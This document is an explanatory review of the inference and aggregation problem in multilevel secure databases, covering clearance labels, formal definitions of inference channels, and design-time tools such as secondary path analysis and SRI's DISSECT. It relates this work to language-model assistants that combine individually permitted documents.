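# Inference and Aggregation in Multilevel Secure Databases, and What They Imply for Language Models That Combine Permitted Documents

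## Background: how permitted data can reveal a secret

The inference problem in database security arises when people work out restricted information from data they are allowed to see. An air force, for example, may keep a flight's destination secret but let staff with a lower clearance see the aircraft's range, payload and departure airfield. Someone can use those three facts to rule out many airfields, then rule out more by checking which of the rest can handle that type of aircraft. They have permission to read every record they use. Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of the research institute SRI International gave this example in a 1991 workshop paper, which Burns (1993) published in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*.

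An assistant built on a language model can likewise combine permitted documents and give its user a conclusion that none of them contains. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asks whether a result drawn from individually authorised sources is authorised for the person who requested it. Database researchers studied an earlier form of that question for much of the 1980s and 1990s.

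### Records, labels and clearances

Most of the database work assumes the relational model, in which data is stored in tables called relations. Each row is a record, and each column holds one attribute, such as a name or a salary. A key is a column, or a set of columns, whose value identifies exactly one record. A query is a request to the database, such as a request for the names of all employees.

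Garvey, Lunt and Stickel's other example is a personnel database. Anyone may see the names and anyone may see the salaries, but the fact that a particular person earns a particular salary is secret. The designer keeps the two apart with three relations:

| Relation | Columns | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| EMPLOYEES | employee number, name, address | everyone |
| SALARIES | salary number, salary | everyone |
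| EMP-SALARIES | employee number, salary number | cleared users |

The employee number is the key of the first relation and the salary number is the key of the second. A user who cannot read the third relation has a list of people and a list of salaries but no shared column to match them by.

A multilevel database holds data at several security levels and shows each user only what that user's clearance allows. The US military's levels run from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret. Researchers often reduce them to two, LOW and HIGH, and a LOW user may read only LOW data. In the personnel example, EMP-SALARIES is HIGH and the other two relations are LOW. Thuraisingham (1987), in *Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines*, pointed out that a database usually protects smaller units than an operating system does, sometimes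 labeling a single value rather than a whole file.

Levels alone cannot separate one secret project from another, so the military adds categories, such as one for each project. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) describes a full label as a level and a set of categories, and the set is called a compartment. A record's label is its classification, and a user's label is a clearance. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Top secret with category A dominates secret with category A, but not secret with category B. Each added category doubles the number of possible labels, so four levels and eight categories give 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024, although a scheme that Sandhu reproduces from military practice needs only 21.

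The standard model, which Bell and LaPadula developed in the 1970s, has two access rules. A program running for a user may read an object only if the program's label dominates the object's, so nobody reads above their level. The program may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the program's. The second rule exists because a program, unlike a cleared person, may contain hidden hostile code that copies secrets into an unclassified file.

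A document that combines information from several sources needs a label of its own. The usual choice is the least upper bound, which is the lowest label that dominates all the source labels. To find it, take the highest level among the sources and pool their categories:

| Labels of the sources | Least upper bound |
|---|---|
| secret; unclassified | secret |
| top secret with A; secret with B | top secret with A and B |
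| unclassified; unclassified; unclassified | unclassified |

Dorothy Denning, whose axioms Sandhu sets out, required that if information may flow from A to C and from B to C, then the combination of A and B may also flow to C. This requirement is sensible for most purposes, but it means that a reader cleared for each source is also cleared for any synthesis of them. The result in the last row of the table is therefore unclassified, no matter how many sources are combined.

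### Permission-filtered retrieval

Workplace assistants commonly answer from an organisation's own documents by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for passages relevant to the user's request and adds them to the language model's input. Permission-filtered retrieval gives the model only documents that the user may open. Microsoft describes a deployed version in its documentation of semantic indexing for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The index covers the whole organisation's content, but a search returns only content that the current user may already read. *Permit* (2026) lists this kind of filtering as a common form of access control in such systems, along with redacting sensitive fields from the final answer.

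Like the military read rule, the filter checks each document separately. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) observes that traditional permission rules do little to constrain what a model generates once it has the documents. Evaluations of access control tend not to cover what the model does with permitted documents either. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 118 papers on protecting these systems by what each one measured. The papers in its access-control family test whether a system keeps unauthorised documents out of retrieval and out of the answer. A system could pass such a test perfectly and still tell a user where the aircraft is going, if the user is allowed to read the range, payload and departure records.

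Company permissions differ from military labels in that they depend largely on job roles and on owners' decisions to share a file. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in the US National Computer Security Center's 1996 survey *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems*, note that research up to then had dealt only with leaks of classified information to people without clearance, and not with cleared people who learn something their job does not require. At a 1989 workshop, Gary Smith of George Mason University had already given the example of a rule that managers may see salaries only for people below them in the chain of command, which does not fit readily into levels and compartments (summarised in Lunt, 1990, *Research Directions in Database Security, II*).

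### Direct disclosure, inference, aggregation and covert channels

Direct disclosure means showing a user data that is itself restricted. It can happen by mistake, as when someone with HIGH clearance logs in at LOW and types in HIGH data. The database then labels the entry LOW, and every LOW user can read it. Correct labels and enforcement prevent direct disclosure, though Ashby and colleagues warn that getting a complicated set of labels right is hard work.

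With inference, the user receives only LOW data and deduces the rest, often with less than full confidence. If the designer of the personnel database adds each employee's start date to the SALARIES relation, the database acquires an inference channel, a route from permitted data to a protected fact. Start dates are not sensitive, and colleagues tend to know them. But if a user knows when a colleague joined and finds only one salary record with that date, the user learns the colleague's salary without opening EMP-SALARIES. Putting the start date in EMPLOYEES instead closes the route. Nothing in the database marks the start date as dangerous, because the danger depends on what colleagues know, which the database does not record.

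An aggregation problem exists where a collection has a higher classification than any item in it. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is LOW and the whole book is HIGH. Ashby and colleagues treat inference as a vulnerability and aggregation as a type of classification rule, which organisations often adopt to make some inference harder. The full telephone book might reveal the agency's size, for instance, or the staffing of one office. Sushil Jajodia's paper in the volume that Burns edited instead counts aggregation as part of the inference problem. The narrower usage is helpful because it separates the rule from its purpose. To decide sensibly how many entries are too many, somebody has to know which fact the rule is meant to protect.

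A covert channel, unlike the other three, needs an active participant at HIGH. In Sandhu's example, a hostile program running at secret either takes up a large amount of memory or leaves it free. An unclassified program then requests a large amount and observes whether the system grants it. Each attempt passes a little information downwards, and without countermeasures such channels can reach several million bits per second. Neither program breaks the read rule or the write rule, because memory use is not a labelled object. Inference needs neither a participant at HIGH nor any HIGH data, whereas a covert channel has nothing to send if the secret is not on the system. A user who deduces a salary from LOW records gets the same answer whether or not the database ever held the HIGH relation.

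### Why stronger enforcement of labels does not help

In 1985 the US Department of Defense issued criteria that graded computer systems, from lowest to highest, as D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 or A1. Systems graded C let owners decide who reads their data. B1 adds mandatory labels, B2 and above bring increasing assurance, particularly against covert channels, and A1 requires verified protection. But Ashby and colleagues say that an A1 database is "just as effective (or ineffective)" as a B1 database at resisting inference, and Jajodia likewise says that a database meeting every A1 requirement still permits information flows that violate the security policy.

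The weakness lies in the data, in what they mean to people who know the subject, and in the labels the designer chose. A higher grade gives more certainty that no LOW user reads a HIGH record, but the user in the salary example never tries to read one. Tracking where each result came from does not help either if the system labels results by least upper bound, because a conclusion drawn entirely from LOW records is then labeled LOW.

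Changing the labels can help, but it can also mean giving people clearances they should not have. At the extreme, an organisation could remove the inference problem by labelling everything HIGH and clearing every user for HIGH. Jajodia discusses a milder case, in which the amount of fuel a plane needs gives some indication of its secret destination. Hiding the fuel figure would mean clearing everyone who fuels the planes to the secret level. If many destinations need the same amount of fuel, it may be more sensible to accept the leak.

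Thuraisingham proposed a stricter read rule. The user's clearance must still cover the object, and the object must not give the user any new unauthorised information when combined with everything the user has already read and knows from outside. This rule is much closer to what the owner of the secret wants, but it is far harder to enforce, because checking the new condition requires knowing what the user already knows, while checking clearance only requires comparing two labels.

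### From statistical databases to the 1996 survey

The textbook *Security in Computing* dates the inference problem back at least to 1970, when L. J. Hoffman and W. F. Miller published an article called "Getting a Personal Dossier from a Statistical Data Bank". The early concern was with databases such as a census, which should give out totals and averages without exposing anyone's individual record. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, showed how this can fail, using nine imaginary political donors. The database gives only totals for groups of three donors who share an attribute, and the user knows who belongs to each group. There are twelve such totals, and ten of them are enough to find what donor 1 gave:

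| Group | Donors | Total given |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1, 2, 3 | $270,000 |
| Sugar | 4, 5, 6 | $120,000 |
| Oil | 7, 8, 9 | $540,000 |
| Democrat | 1, 4, 7 | $186,000 |
| Republican | 2, 5, 8 | $564,000 |
| Independent | 3, 6, 9 | $180,000 |
| High favouritism from the administration | 1, 6, 8 | $510,000 |
| Medium favouritism | 2, 4, 9 | $246,000 |
| Northeast | 1, 4, 5 | $90,000 |
| West | 2, 6, 9 | $330,000 |

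The sum of the steel, Democrat and high-favouritism totals counts donor 1 three times and donors 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 once each. The sum of the oil, independent and medium-favouritism totals counts donor 9 three times and the same six donors once each. Both sums are $966,000, so donors 1 and 9 gave the same amount. The same method works for donors 2 and 6. The steel, Republican and medium-favouritism totals add up to $1,080,000, and the sugar, independent and high-favouritism totals add up to $810,000. Donor 2 therefore gave $90,000 more than donor 6, a third of the difference. Subtracting the Northeast total from the sugar total shows that donor 6 gave $30,000 more than donor 1. The West total must then be three times donor 1's gift plus $150,000, so donor 1 gave $60,000.

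No single total in the table reveals this. Dobkin and colleagues concluded that access control was unsuited to the problem, because whether a query is safe depends on what the user has already learned from earlier queries.

Work on military secrecy began separately. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) gave a mathematical model of a secure computer, and Denning published a lattice model of information flow in 1976. The two subjects came together in the 1980s, when the US military wanted databases that could hold data at several classification levels. A 1982 summer study set the research agenda, and work on SeaView, SRI's multilevel database prototype, still followed it in 1991. Denning wrote a preliminary note on inference in multilevel databases in 1986. Over the next two years, Matthew Morgenstern at SRI, Thuraisingham at Honeywell and Thomas Hinke at the contractor TRW published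 early methods for dealing with such inference.

The Air Force's Rome laboratory then paid for a small workshop every year from 1988 to 1991, and about twenty people attended the second and the fourth. Commercial products were in development by this time. Lunt records that in 1989 the National Computer Security Center was supporting prototypes by Oracle and Teradata at grades C2 and B1, and that inference controls were planned only for later prototypes at B3 and A1.

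The Center's official 1991 interpretation of the grading criteria for databases left out inference and aggregation because no technique was widely accepted yet. The 1996 survey was one of five companion volumes meant to cover the omitted topics, and it offered guidance without setting new criteria. By then researchers had produced formal definitions, design tools and several run-time mechanisms, but Ashby and colleagues still judged that the multilevel databases available at the time could not solve the inference problem.

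## What counts as an inference channel

To find inference channels, one must first decide which deductions count. A user who works out a colleague's exact salary from LOW records has clearly used one. It is less clear whether a channel exists when a user can only narrow a secret down to two possibilities, or would need months of work to deduce it. From 1984 onwards, researchers proposed several definitions that give different results for such cases.

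### What the user knows

Dorothy Denning's 1986 definition is the simplest. As Ashby and colleagues describe it, a user's permissions divide the database into VISIBLE, the set of data elements the user may access, and INVISIBLE, the set of all the others. KNOWN is the set of data elements the user knows, whether from earlier queries or from elsewhere. There is an inference problem if KNOWN and INVISIBLE overlap.

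In the personnel database, the rows of EMP-SALARIES are INVISIBLE to a LOW user. If the designer puts start dates in SALARIES, a user who recognises a colleague's salary record by its date can match an employee number to a salary number. That match is a row of EMP-SALARIES, so the set of facts the user can infer overlaps with the set that is INVISIBLE to them.

This definition is close to what the owner of a secret cares about, but it also counts cases where nobody infers anything. If a cleared friend tells the user the salary, the sets overlap in the same way. The definition also misses protected facts that the database does not hold, such as a destination that nobody typed in, because INVISIBLE contains only data elements. Denning accepted a similar limit by adopting the closed-world assumption, under which the database contains both the conclusion and everything the user reasons from.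 Ashby and colleagues list eleven kinds of information that people use to make inferences, from column names and missing records to common sense, and only seven fit within the assumption.

Like Thuraisingham's stricter read rule, the definition also depends on what each user already knows, so a designer cannot apply it in advance.

### What follows from the data

*Unwinding and Inference Control* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1984) proposed a definition two years before Denning. The definition refers to labels rather than to any particular user, so a designer can at least try to check it before anyone logs in.

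The notation x → y means that one can infer y from x, where x may be one item or a set of items. Every item implies itself, and if x → y and y → z, then x → z. A set is inferentially closed if it contains everything one can infer from its members. A database has an inference problem if the set of all responses it could give at or below some label L is not inferentially closed.

Suppose LOW users may read each employee's job grade and a pay scale that gives one salary for each grade, but the salaries of named employees are HIGH. Each employee's salary follows from LOW data but is not itself LOW, so the LOW set is not closed. The designer can close it by making the salaries LOW, or by making either the grades or the pay scale HIGH.

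Goguen and Meseguer did not specify which rules of inference the arrow stands for, but they expected it to be something like first-order logic or statistical inference. They noted that for most systems of interest, the question of whether a fact b follows from a set of facts A is at best semidecidable. This means that some procedure can always confirm in finite time that b follows when it does, but may run forever when it does not. In logic, for example, a computer can list every possible proof, starting with the shortest. It will eventually reach a proof of b if one exists, but otherwise it may never stop, so a long search without a proof does not show that there is none. A designer may therefore be able to prove that a database has a channel without being able to prove that another database has none.

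Inference channels are somewhat easier to detect in ordinary databases. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel, in their paper in the Burns volume, say that most of these can be modeled with propositional logic, which deals with fixed statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". A computer can check every combination of true and false, so it always reaches an answer eventually, although 30 statements give more than a billion combinations. Systems that also store general rules, such as "all birds can fly", may need first-order logic, and then nobody can be sure whether a channel exists until somebody finds one.

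Chen (2005), in *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases*, points out that Goguen and Meseguer did not consider information from outside the database or how hard an inference is to make. Their arrow also either holds or does not, so it poorly describes what a user knows after narrowing a secret down without finding it.

### How much the user learns

Denning and Morgenstern proposed a measure for such cases in 1986. It gives the share of a user's uncertainty about y that disappears when the user learns x:

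INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − H(y given x)) / H(y)

H is entropy, information theory's measure of uncertainty, expressed in bits. If there are n equally likely possibilities, H is log₂ n. This is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one, if each question halves the remaining possibilities.

Suppose an engineer works on one of eight equally likely projects. The user's uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The user then learns which building the engineer works in, and only two of the projects are there. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so INFER is (3 − 1) / 3, or about 0.67. INFER would be 0 if learning the building left the uncertainty unchanged, and 1 if it identified the project.

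Ashby and colleagues find the measure especially useful because it makes inference a matter of degree. But a share of the original uncertainty is not the same thing as closeness to the answer, as a few more cases show:

| Possibilities at first | Possibilities left | INFER | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 in 2 |
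| 1,024 | 32 | 0.50 | 1 in 32 |

The user is equally likely to guess the secret in the top three rows, yet the scores differ a good deal. The top and bottom rows have the same score, although the user in the top row is sixteen times as likely to guess correctly. An organisation that counted only scores above 0.6 as channels would ignore the case with four projects, where the user ends up with an even chance of being right.

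Another difficulty is that the usual formula for H(y given x) averages over all the values x might take. Suppose a plane has eight equally likely destinations, seven of which need the same amount of fuel and one of which needs much more. Learning the fuel figure leaves, on average, about 2.46 of the original 3 bits of uncertainty, so INFER is only 0.18. But when the plane takes on the larger amount, the user knows its destination.

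Denning and Morgenstern themselves raised two objections to the measure. First, H(y given x) is difficult or impossible to determine in most cases, because it requires knowing how likely each possible secret is, given each thing the user might see. Second, the measure leaves out the effort an inference takes. With few exceptions, a person can recover an encrypted message by trying every possible key. In principle, the encrypted text therefore leaves no uncertainty about the original, and INFER is 1, the same as if the sender had not encrypted it, even though trying every key is hardly feasible in practice. Ashby and colleagues, and Chen after them, print the remaining uncertainty in this example as 1, but it should be 0 according to the formula.

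A later proposal by Hale, Threet and Shenoi uses a list of approximate inferences that the organisation can tolerate, instead of a single score. It works with approximate rules, such as one that engineers start on about $40,000. The database administrator must write the list, and a new chain of rules counts as a possible compromise if its conclusion is at least as precise as an inference on it. The administrator can decide that a salary to the nearest $20,000 is acceptable and a salary to the nearest $1,000 is not, without estimating any probabilities.

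### Forward from the data and back from the secret

Morgenstern used INFER to trace what someone could infer from a core, such as all the records and rules that LOW users can see. Everything that can be inferred from the core is its sphere of influence, which the designer finds by reasoning forward from the core. In Chen's version, y is in the sphere if INFER(x → y) is above a chosen threshold for some x in the core. The system is safe if, for every label, the sphere of the data at or below that label contains nothing with a higher or incomparable label. Two labels are incomparable if neither dominates the other, as with secret with category A and secret with category B, so this condition also covers leaks between projects.

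Partial inferences can weaken when chained, unlike Goguen and Meseguer's arrows. In Chen's example, a person's street gives some indication of who the person is, and the person's identity may give some indication of what a project is about. But somebody who knows only the street where a project member lives learns less about the project than somebody who knows who the member is. Each link may be above the threshold even when the whole chain is below it. A designer who treats every link as certain will therefore report some channels that leak very little.

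Testing facts one at a time, as Chen's wording suggests, can also miss channels. Suppose there are eight projects on a list, and each of three unrelated facts rules out half of those still on it. Any one fact removes 1 bit out of 3, which gives an INFER of 0.33, so each passes if the threshold is 0.5. But all three together identify the project. The x in the formula must therefore be able to stand for a combination of items, which is how the survey's account of Morgenstern's core seems to treat it.

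Morgenstern's inference channel works in the opposite direction, with the designer starting from a HIGH item and reasoning back to the lower or incomparable data that contribute to inferences about it. This is more convenient for protecting one particular secret, because the designer need not explore everything that follows from LOW data, most of which is harmless. Chen defines a channel more narrowly as the minimum set of data needed to deduce the sensitive information. Hiding any one item in that set closes the channel, although the same secret may have other channels.

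Garvey, Lunt and Stickel called this work theoretically appealing but said it had proven impractical to implement. It relies on INFER, so it needs the same probabilities that Denning and Morgenstern had said were hard to obtain.

### Deductive, abductive and probabilistic channels

The SRI researchers instead divided channels into three types, according to how much a LOW user has to add to the stored data.

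A deductive channel exists if someone can prove the protected fact from LOW data alone. The pay scale is an example, because the database holds both the grade and the salary that goes with it.

In an abductive channel, the proof has a gap that the user could fill with a LOW fact that may not be in the database. Chen gives an example from the Second World War. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam, who had gone to work at the secret atomic bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, wrote to an astronomer without saying where he was, but mentioned that he had seen the star Canopus on the horizon. He later realised that the astronomer could have worked out his latitude, because Canopus is not visible north of the 38th parallel. A reader who didn't know this about Canopus could not have worked out the latitude from the letter alone.

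Abduction more commonly means reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. Ulam also reasoned this way. Before leaving for New Mexico, he borrowed a guidebook to the state from the library and found on the borrowers' slip the names of colleagues who had been disappearing into secret war jobs. He concluded that they had gone to the same place. With an abductive channel, the designer does this reasoning, rather than the user. The designer treats the protected fact as the thing to be explained, looks for assumptions that would complete a proof of it, and judges whether a LOW user is likely to know them. A user who knows them needs only ordinary deduction to reach the protected fact.

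The start dates in SALARIES also create an abductive channel. To prove that a user might learn a colleague's salary, the designer has to assume that the user knows the colleague's start date and that few salary records share it. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel considered such assumptions plausible and concluded that the design was not secure. But the second assumption depends on the data. It is more likely to hold in an office of twelve than at a company that hires 500 people every September, where the same tables might be reasonably safe.

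SRI's theorem-proving program assigns a cost to each proof step and each assumption. It finds only deductive channels if assumptions have infinite cost, and short proofs that rely on many assumptions if their cost is low. A high total cost represents a difficult inference, and according to Lunt's summary of the workshop, one could argue that a secret is safe enough if the cost is sufficiently high. This partly answers the objection about the encrypted message, which would have a channel with a very high cost.

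The designer chooses these costs, however, and they depend on who is reasoning. A proof too long for a clerk may be easy for one with a language-model assistant. Under Goguen and Meseguer's definition, the assistant makes no difference, because the conclusion follows from the data whether or not anyone draws it.

A probabilistic channel exists if a LOW user could infer the protected fact with a degree of belief above an acceptable limit. The designer also considers how likely the user is to know the facts needed for the inference. SRI's example is the flight whose destination is secret. For such cases, Garvey and his colleagues suggested evidential reasoning, a method that can assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them.

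Suppose the aircraft's range, payload and departure airfield give 0.9 support to the conclusion that it is going to airfield A, B or C, with the other 0.1 left uncommitted. Suppose also that records of which airfields can handle the aircraft give 0.8 support to the conclusion that it is going to A or D. Only A is on both lists. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, together they give A support of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, although neither singled out A. With a limit of 0.5, this is an inference channel. Ordinary Bayesian probability would have required the designer to split the 0.9 among A, B and C at the start. Garvey and his colleagues objected that this introduces information nobody has.

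Multiplying by the likelihood that a user knows the facts can hide an inference channel. If half of LOW users have seen the airfield records, the figure for that half is still 0.72, but a designer who multiplies it by 0.5 gets 0.36 and might decide that there is no channel.

Garvey and his colleagues regarded abductive channels as much more serious than deductive ones, because most channels depend on something an ordinary user knows that is not in the database. Their three types classify channels by how complete the user's evidence is, and each type covers many methods. In *A systematic literature review of inference strategies*, Woodall and Brereton (2010) drew on 63 sources and found 127 ways of inferring secret information.

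### The Basic Security Principle

In 1988 the computer security researcher Catherine Meadows stated the Basic Security Principle. As Ashby and colleagues give it, the label of a data item should dominate the labels of all the data affecting it. Otherwise information can flow into the item from data that its readers are not allowed to see. The principle does not require a designer to model anyone's reasoning.

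The principle applies to query results as well as stored data. In an example by Jajodia in the Burns volume, an unclassified relation lists employees and their projects, and a secret relation lists projects and their types. An unclassified user asks for the names of employees whose projects appear in both relations. Every name in the answer is unclassified, but the secret relation affects which names appear, so the answer should be secret.

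It also gives a reason for keeping start dates out of SALARIES. Putting the right date beside a salary requires knowing who earns it, so every value in the column depends on the secret pairing of employees and salaries, whereas the same dates in EMPLOYEES do not. A designer can see this without asking what colleagues know about each other. But the principle would also rule out a column showing whether the employee prefers tea or coffee, which would rarely identify anyone.

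Whether the principle prevents inference depends on what "affecting" means. In the pay-scale example, an employee's grade affects the salary, but not the reverse. The design satisfies the principle because the salary's HIGH label dominates the grade's LOW label, but any LOW user can look up the grade and find the salary from it. To prevent this, the designer has to define "affecting" more broadly, so that one item affects another whenever knowing the first changes how likely the second is to have a given value. Job titles, departments and years of service would then have to be HIGH too, since each can help a user infer pay.

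Ashby and colleagues report that the principle is hard to follow in practice because the number of potential inferences can be very large and nobody can anticipate all of them.

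## Finding channels when the database is designed

Designers cannot anticipate every inference, but they can search for certain kinds before the database goes into use. They search the schema, which describes the database's relations, columns, keys and labels but contains no records. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel, with their SRI colleague Xiaolei Qian, argued for starting with the schema in a paper for IFIP WG 11.3's *Sixth Working Conference on Database Security* (1992). A schema seldom changes, so designers seldom need to repeat the analysis, whereas a search through the records may be out of date as soon as a record changes.

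### Columns that determine other columns

Much of this work starts from functional dependencies. Column X functionally determines column Y, written X → Y, if any two records with the same X must have the same Y. X and Y can also be groups of columns. Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, describe a company that pays everyone of the same rank the same salary, so rank → salary. Ranks are LOW and salaries are HIGH. LOW users know their own salaries, so by looking up ranks they learn the salary of every colleague of the same rank. In the earlier pay-scale example, the database held a list of salaries by grade. Here LOW users cannot read any such list, but each already knows the salary for one rank.

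To infer a salary from a rank, a user must know which salary goes with that rank, not only that rank determines salary. Su and Ozsoyoglu assume that users have this knowledge for every dependency. This assumption is too cautious for a clerk who knows the pay for only one rank, but it is about right for another of their examples, in which a student's grades determine a grade-point average that anyone can calculate.

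Their remedy is to raise labels until they fit the dependencies. For each dependency X → Y, at least one column in X must be labeled at least as high as every column in Y, so the company has to label ranks HIGH too. Lowering the label on salaries would also make the labels consistent, but it would reveal what the company wanted to protect.

For the grade-point average, this rule requires only one course to be HIGH, which hides the exact average but still allows a close estimate. If a student has taken twenty equally weighted courses marked from 0 to 4, someone who sees nineteen of the grades can narrow the average to a range of 0.2.

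The designer has to check only the dependencies on the original list, even though others follow from them. For example, job title → rank and rank → salary together imply job title → salary. If rank is classified at least as high as salary, and job title at least as high as rank, then job title is also classified at least as high as salary, and the derived dependency needs no separate check. This saves a lot of work, because the number of derived dependencies can grow exponentially with the length of the list. But hiding one attribute can require hiding many others, as when this company has to hide ranks and then job titles in order to hide salaries.

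Labels on individual records can leak through a different kind of regularity. Suppose a database lists which warships carry which weapons on a mission, and every ship on the mission carries the same weapons. Su and Ozsoyoglu use a mission with three ships and three weapons, which gives nine records. A two-level version might label them like this:

| | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 | Weapon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
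| Ship 1 | LOW | LOW | LOW |
| Ship 2 | LOW | LOW | HIGH |
| Ship 3 | LOW | HIGH | HIGH |

A LOW user can see from ship 3's record for weapon 1 that ship 3 is on the mission, and from ship 1's record for weapon 3 that the mission uses weapon 3. Since all the ships carry the same weapons, ship 3 must carry weapon 3. The user can work out the other two HIGH records in the same way.

This is a multivalued dependency. The mission determines a set of ships and a set of weapons, and the two sets are independent, so the relation has to contain every combination. To close the channel, the designer raises the labels of more records until the remaining LOW records form a complete set of combinations. In this example, the designer has to raise two more records, the one pairing ship 1 with weapon 3 and the one pairing ship 3 with weapon 1. LOW users then see ships 1 and 2 with weapons 1 and 2, and nothing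 that reveals a third ship or weapon. In a longer example with fourteen records, Su and Ozsoyoglu raise four records to protect two. These labels depend on the records, so someone has to recheck them when the records change.

### The price of raising labels

Raising a label takes data away from LOW users who may need it. Su and Ozsoyoglu give each column a weight at each security level, according to its usefulness there, and count the drop in total weight as information loss. The designer wants to close every channel with as little loss as possible, which is harder than it may sound. Suppose three HIGH facts about employees each follow from two LOW columns:

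| HIGH fact | LOW columns that determine it |
|---|---|
| Salary | job grade, years of service |
| Pension | contribution rate, years of service |
| Holiday allowance | contract type, years of service |

Making years of service HIGH closes all three channels. Making job grade, contribution rate and contract type HIGH also closes them, but takes away three columns instead of one. If the whole personnel office uses years of service every day and hardly anyone looks at the other three, making those three HIGH may still be less disruptive.

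Su and Ozsoyoglu proved that deciding whether a designer can close every channel within a given loss is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed set of labels, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one for every schema. The proof shows that such a method would also quickly solve the hitting set problem, the known NP-complete problem of picking a limited number of items that includes at least one from every list, where each row of the table above is a list.

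Su and Ozsoyoglu's own algorithm picks one column to raise from each dependency and calculates the loss for every combination, abandoning any whose loss already exceeds the lowest found so far. Ten dependencies with three columns each give 59,049 combinations, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. They chose an exact method because most applications would presumably have few dependencies. They illustrated it with small examples and did not test it on a working database.

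Raising every column in the table would still close the channels. It is harder to avoid unnecessary restrictions, and a designer with a large schema may have to settle for a good answer instead of the best one. A set of upgrades can be minimal, in the sense that undoing any of them reopens a channel, without being the least restrictive set. If all columns are equally useful, raising job grade, contribution rate and contract type is minimal but restricts three columns when one would be enough. *Minimal Data Upgrading to Prevent Inference and Association Attacks* (Dawson, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, 1999) gives an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem in simple cases and to its square in general. It also identifies a variant that is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

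### Two paths between the same columns

Su and Ozsoyoglu considered only a single relation, but users can combine several. Hinke, at TRW, had proposed searching for such combinations in 1988. At the 1992 IFIP WG 11.3 conference, Leonard Binns of the US Department of Defense formally defined this kind of search, which he called secondary path analysis.

Suppose a consulting firm wants to hide which client each project is for. Its schema has four relations:

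| Relation | Columns | Label |
|---|---|---|
| CONTRACTS | project, client | HIGH |
| STAFFING | project, consultant | LOW |
| VISITS | consultant, site | LOW |
| SITES | site, client | LOW |

The analysis treats each column as a point and each relation as a line joining its columns. It then has four steps:

1. Find every path from project to client that does not use any column or relation twice. One path goes directly through CONTRACTS. The other goes from project to consultant, from consultant to site and from site to client.
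2. Give each path the least upper bound of the labels of its relations. The direct path is HIGH and the longer path is LOW.
3. Report a potential inference channel if the labels differ.
4. Raise the label of at least one relation on the LOW path, or redesign the schema, and run the analysis again.

A LOW user could follow the longer path by looking up who works on the project, where that consultant travels and which company owns the site. The analysis does not use the records, so it cannot measure how much the user would learn. The user would identify the client if the consultant visits only one, but would have six candidates if the consultant visits six.

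In Binns's example, the link between employees and their pay grades is HIGH, but LOW relations give each employee's job, the minimum grade for each job and the salary for each grade. The LOW path leads only to the lowest salary the employee could be earning.

A large schema may produce many such reports. Binns suggested estimating the probability that each step identifies the next item, multiplying the probabilities along the path, and ignoring any path that falls below a threshold. If the three steps from project to client have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 1, the path has a probability of 0.4. These probabilities take work to estimate and change with the data, so Binns also suggested ignoring long paths because people are less likely to notice them, though this reason is weaker when software does the searching.

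The method also works only if the HIGH relation is in the schema. If the firm deleted CONTRACTS and kept the contracts in a safe, the channel would remain, but the analysis would find only the LOW path and have nothing to compare it with. Binns made the same point about removing classified data in general.

### DISSECT

SRI built DISSECT (Database Inference System Security Tool) to look for second paths of this kind. *Detection and elimination of inference channels in multilevel relational database systems* (Qian, Stickel and colleagues, 1993) describes it as an aid to both finding and removing channels. The designer supplies a schema written in SeaView's query language, and DISSECT looks for two kinds of channel.

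A compositional channel involves foreign keys, which are columns that hold the key of another relation. If a HIGH foreign key and a chain of LOW foreign keys connect the same two relations, a LOW user may be able to reconstruct the HIGH connection. A type-overlap channel involves columns that hold the same sort of value but were never linked by the designer. If one relation lists a contact telephone number for each project and another lists each employee's telephone number, a user can match the numbers. DISSECT relies on the designer to declare which columns have the same or overlapping types.

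The designer then chooses which channels to close and sets a cost for raising each label. *Elimination of inference channels by optimal upgrading* (Stickel, 1994) treats the choice of labels as a logic problem. For the consulting firm, the condition is that at least one of STAFFING, VISITS and SITES must be HIGH. Each further channel adds another condition. Stickel adapted the Davis–Putnam procedure, a method for finding values that make a set of logical statements true, to search for the solution with the lowest total cost.

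Choosing repairs for all the channels together can give a better result than closing them one by one. Suppose raising STAFFING carries a penalty of 8, VISITS 3 and SITES 10. Raising VISITS closes the firm's channel with the smallest penalty. Suppose the designer can close a second channel by raising either STAFFING or a relation called INVOICES, which carries a penalty of 6. Choosing the best repair for each channel separately means raising VISITS and INVOICES, for a total penalty of 9, but raising STAFFING alone closes both channels for a penalty of 8.

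Ashby and colleagues report that the finished prototype could detect both kinds of channel and remove them by automatically raising the labels of some columns. They give no figures for how many channels it found or missed in a real database. Both kinds are deductive. SRI's researchers had said in their IFIP WG 11.3 paper that they expected deductive channels to be rarer and easier to discover than abductive and probabilistic ones.

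In an example from the same paper, LOW relations list each flight's destination and departure time, its mission, and its cargo, all by flight number. The firm secret is the link between a flight's time and destination and its mission, and anyone can find it by matching flight numbers. Making the mission relation HIGH closes this channel. But a user who knows what a plane is carrying may be able to guess its mission, and nothing in the schema connects the two. The researchers intended DISSECT to ask the designer about connections like this one. They acknowledged that asking about every pair of columns would be burdensome; a schema with 200 columns has 19,900 pairs.

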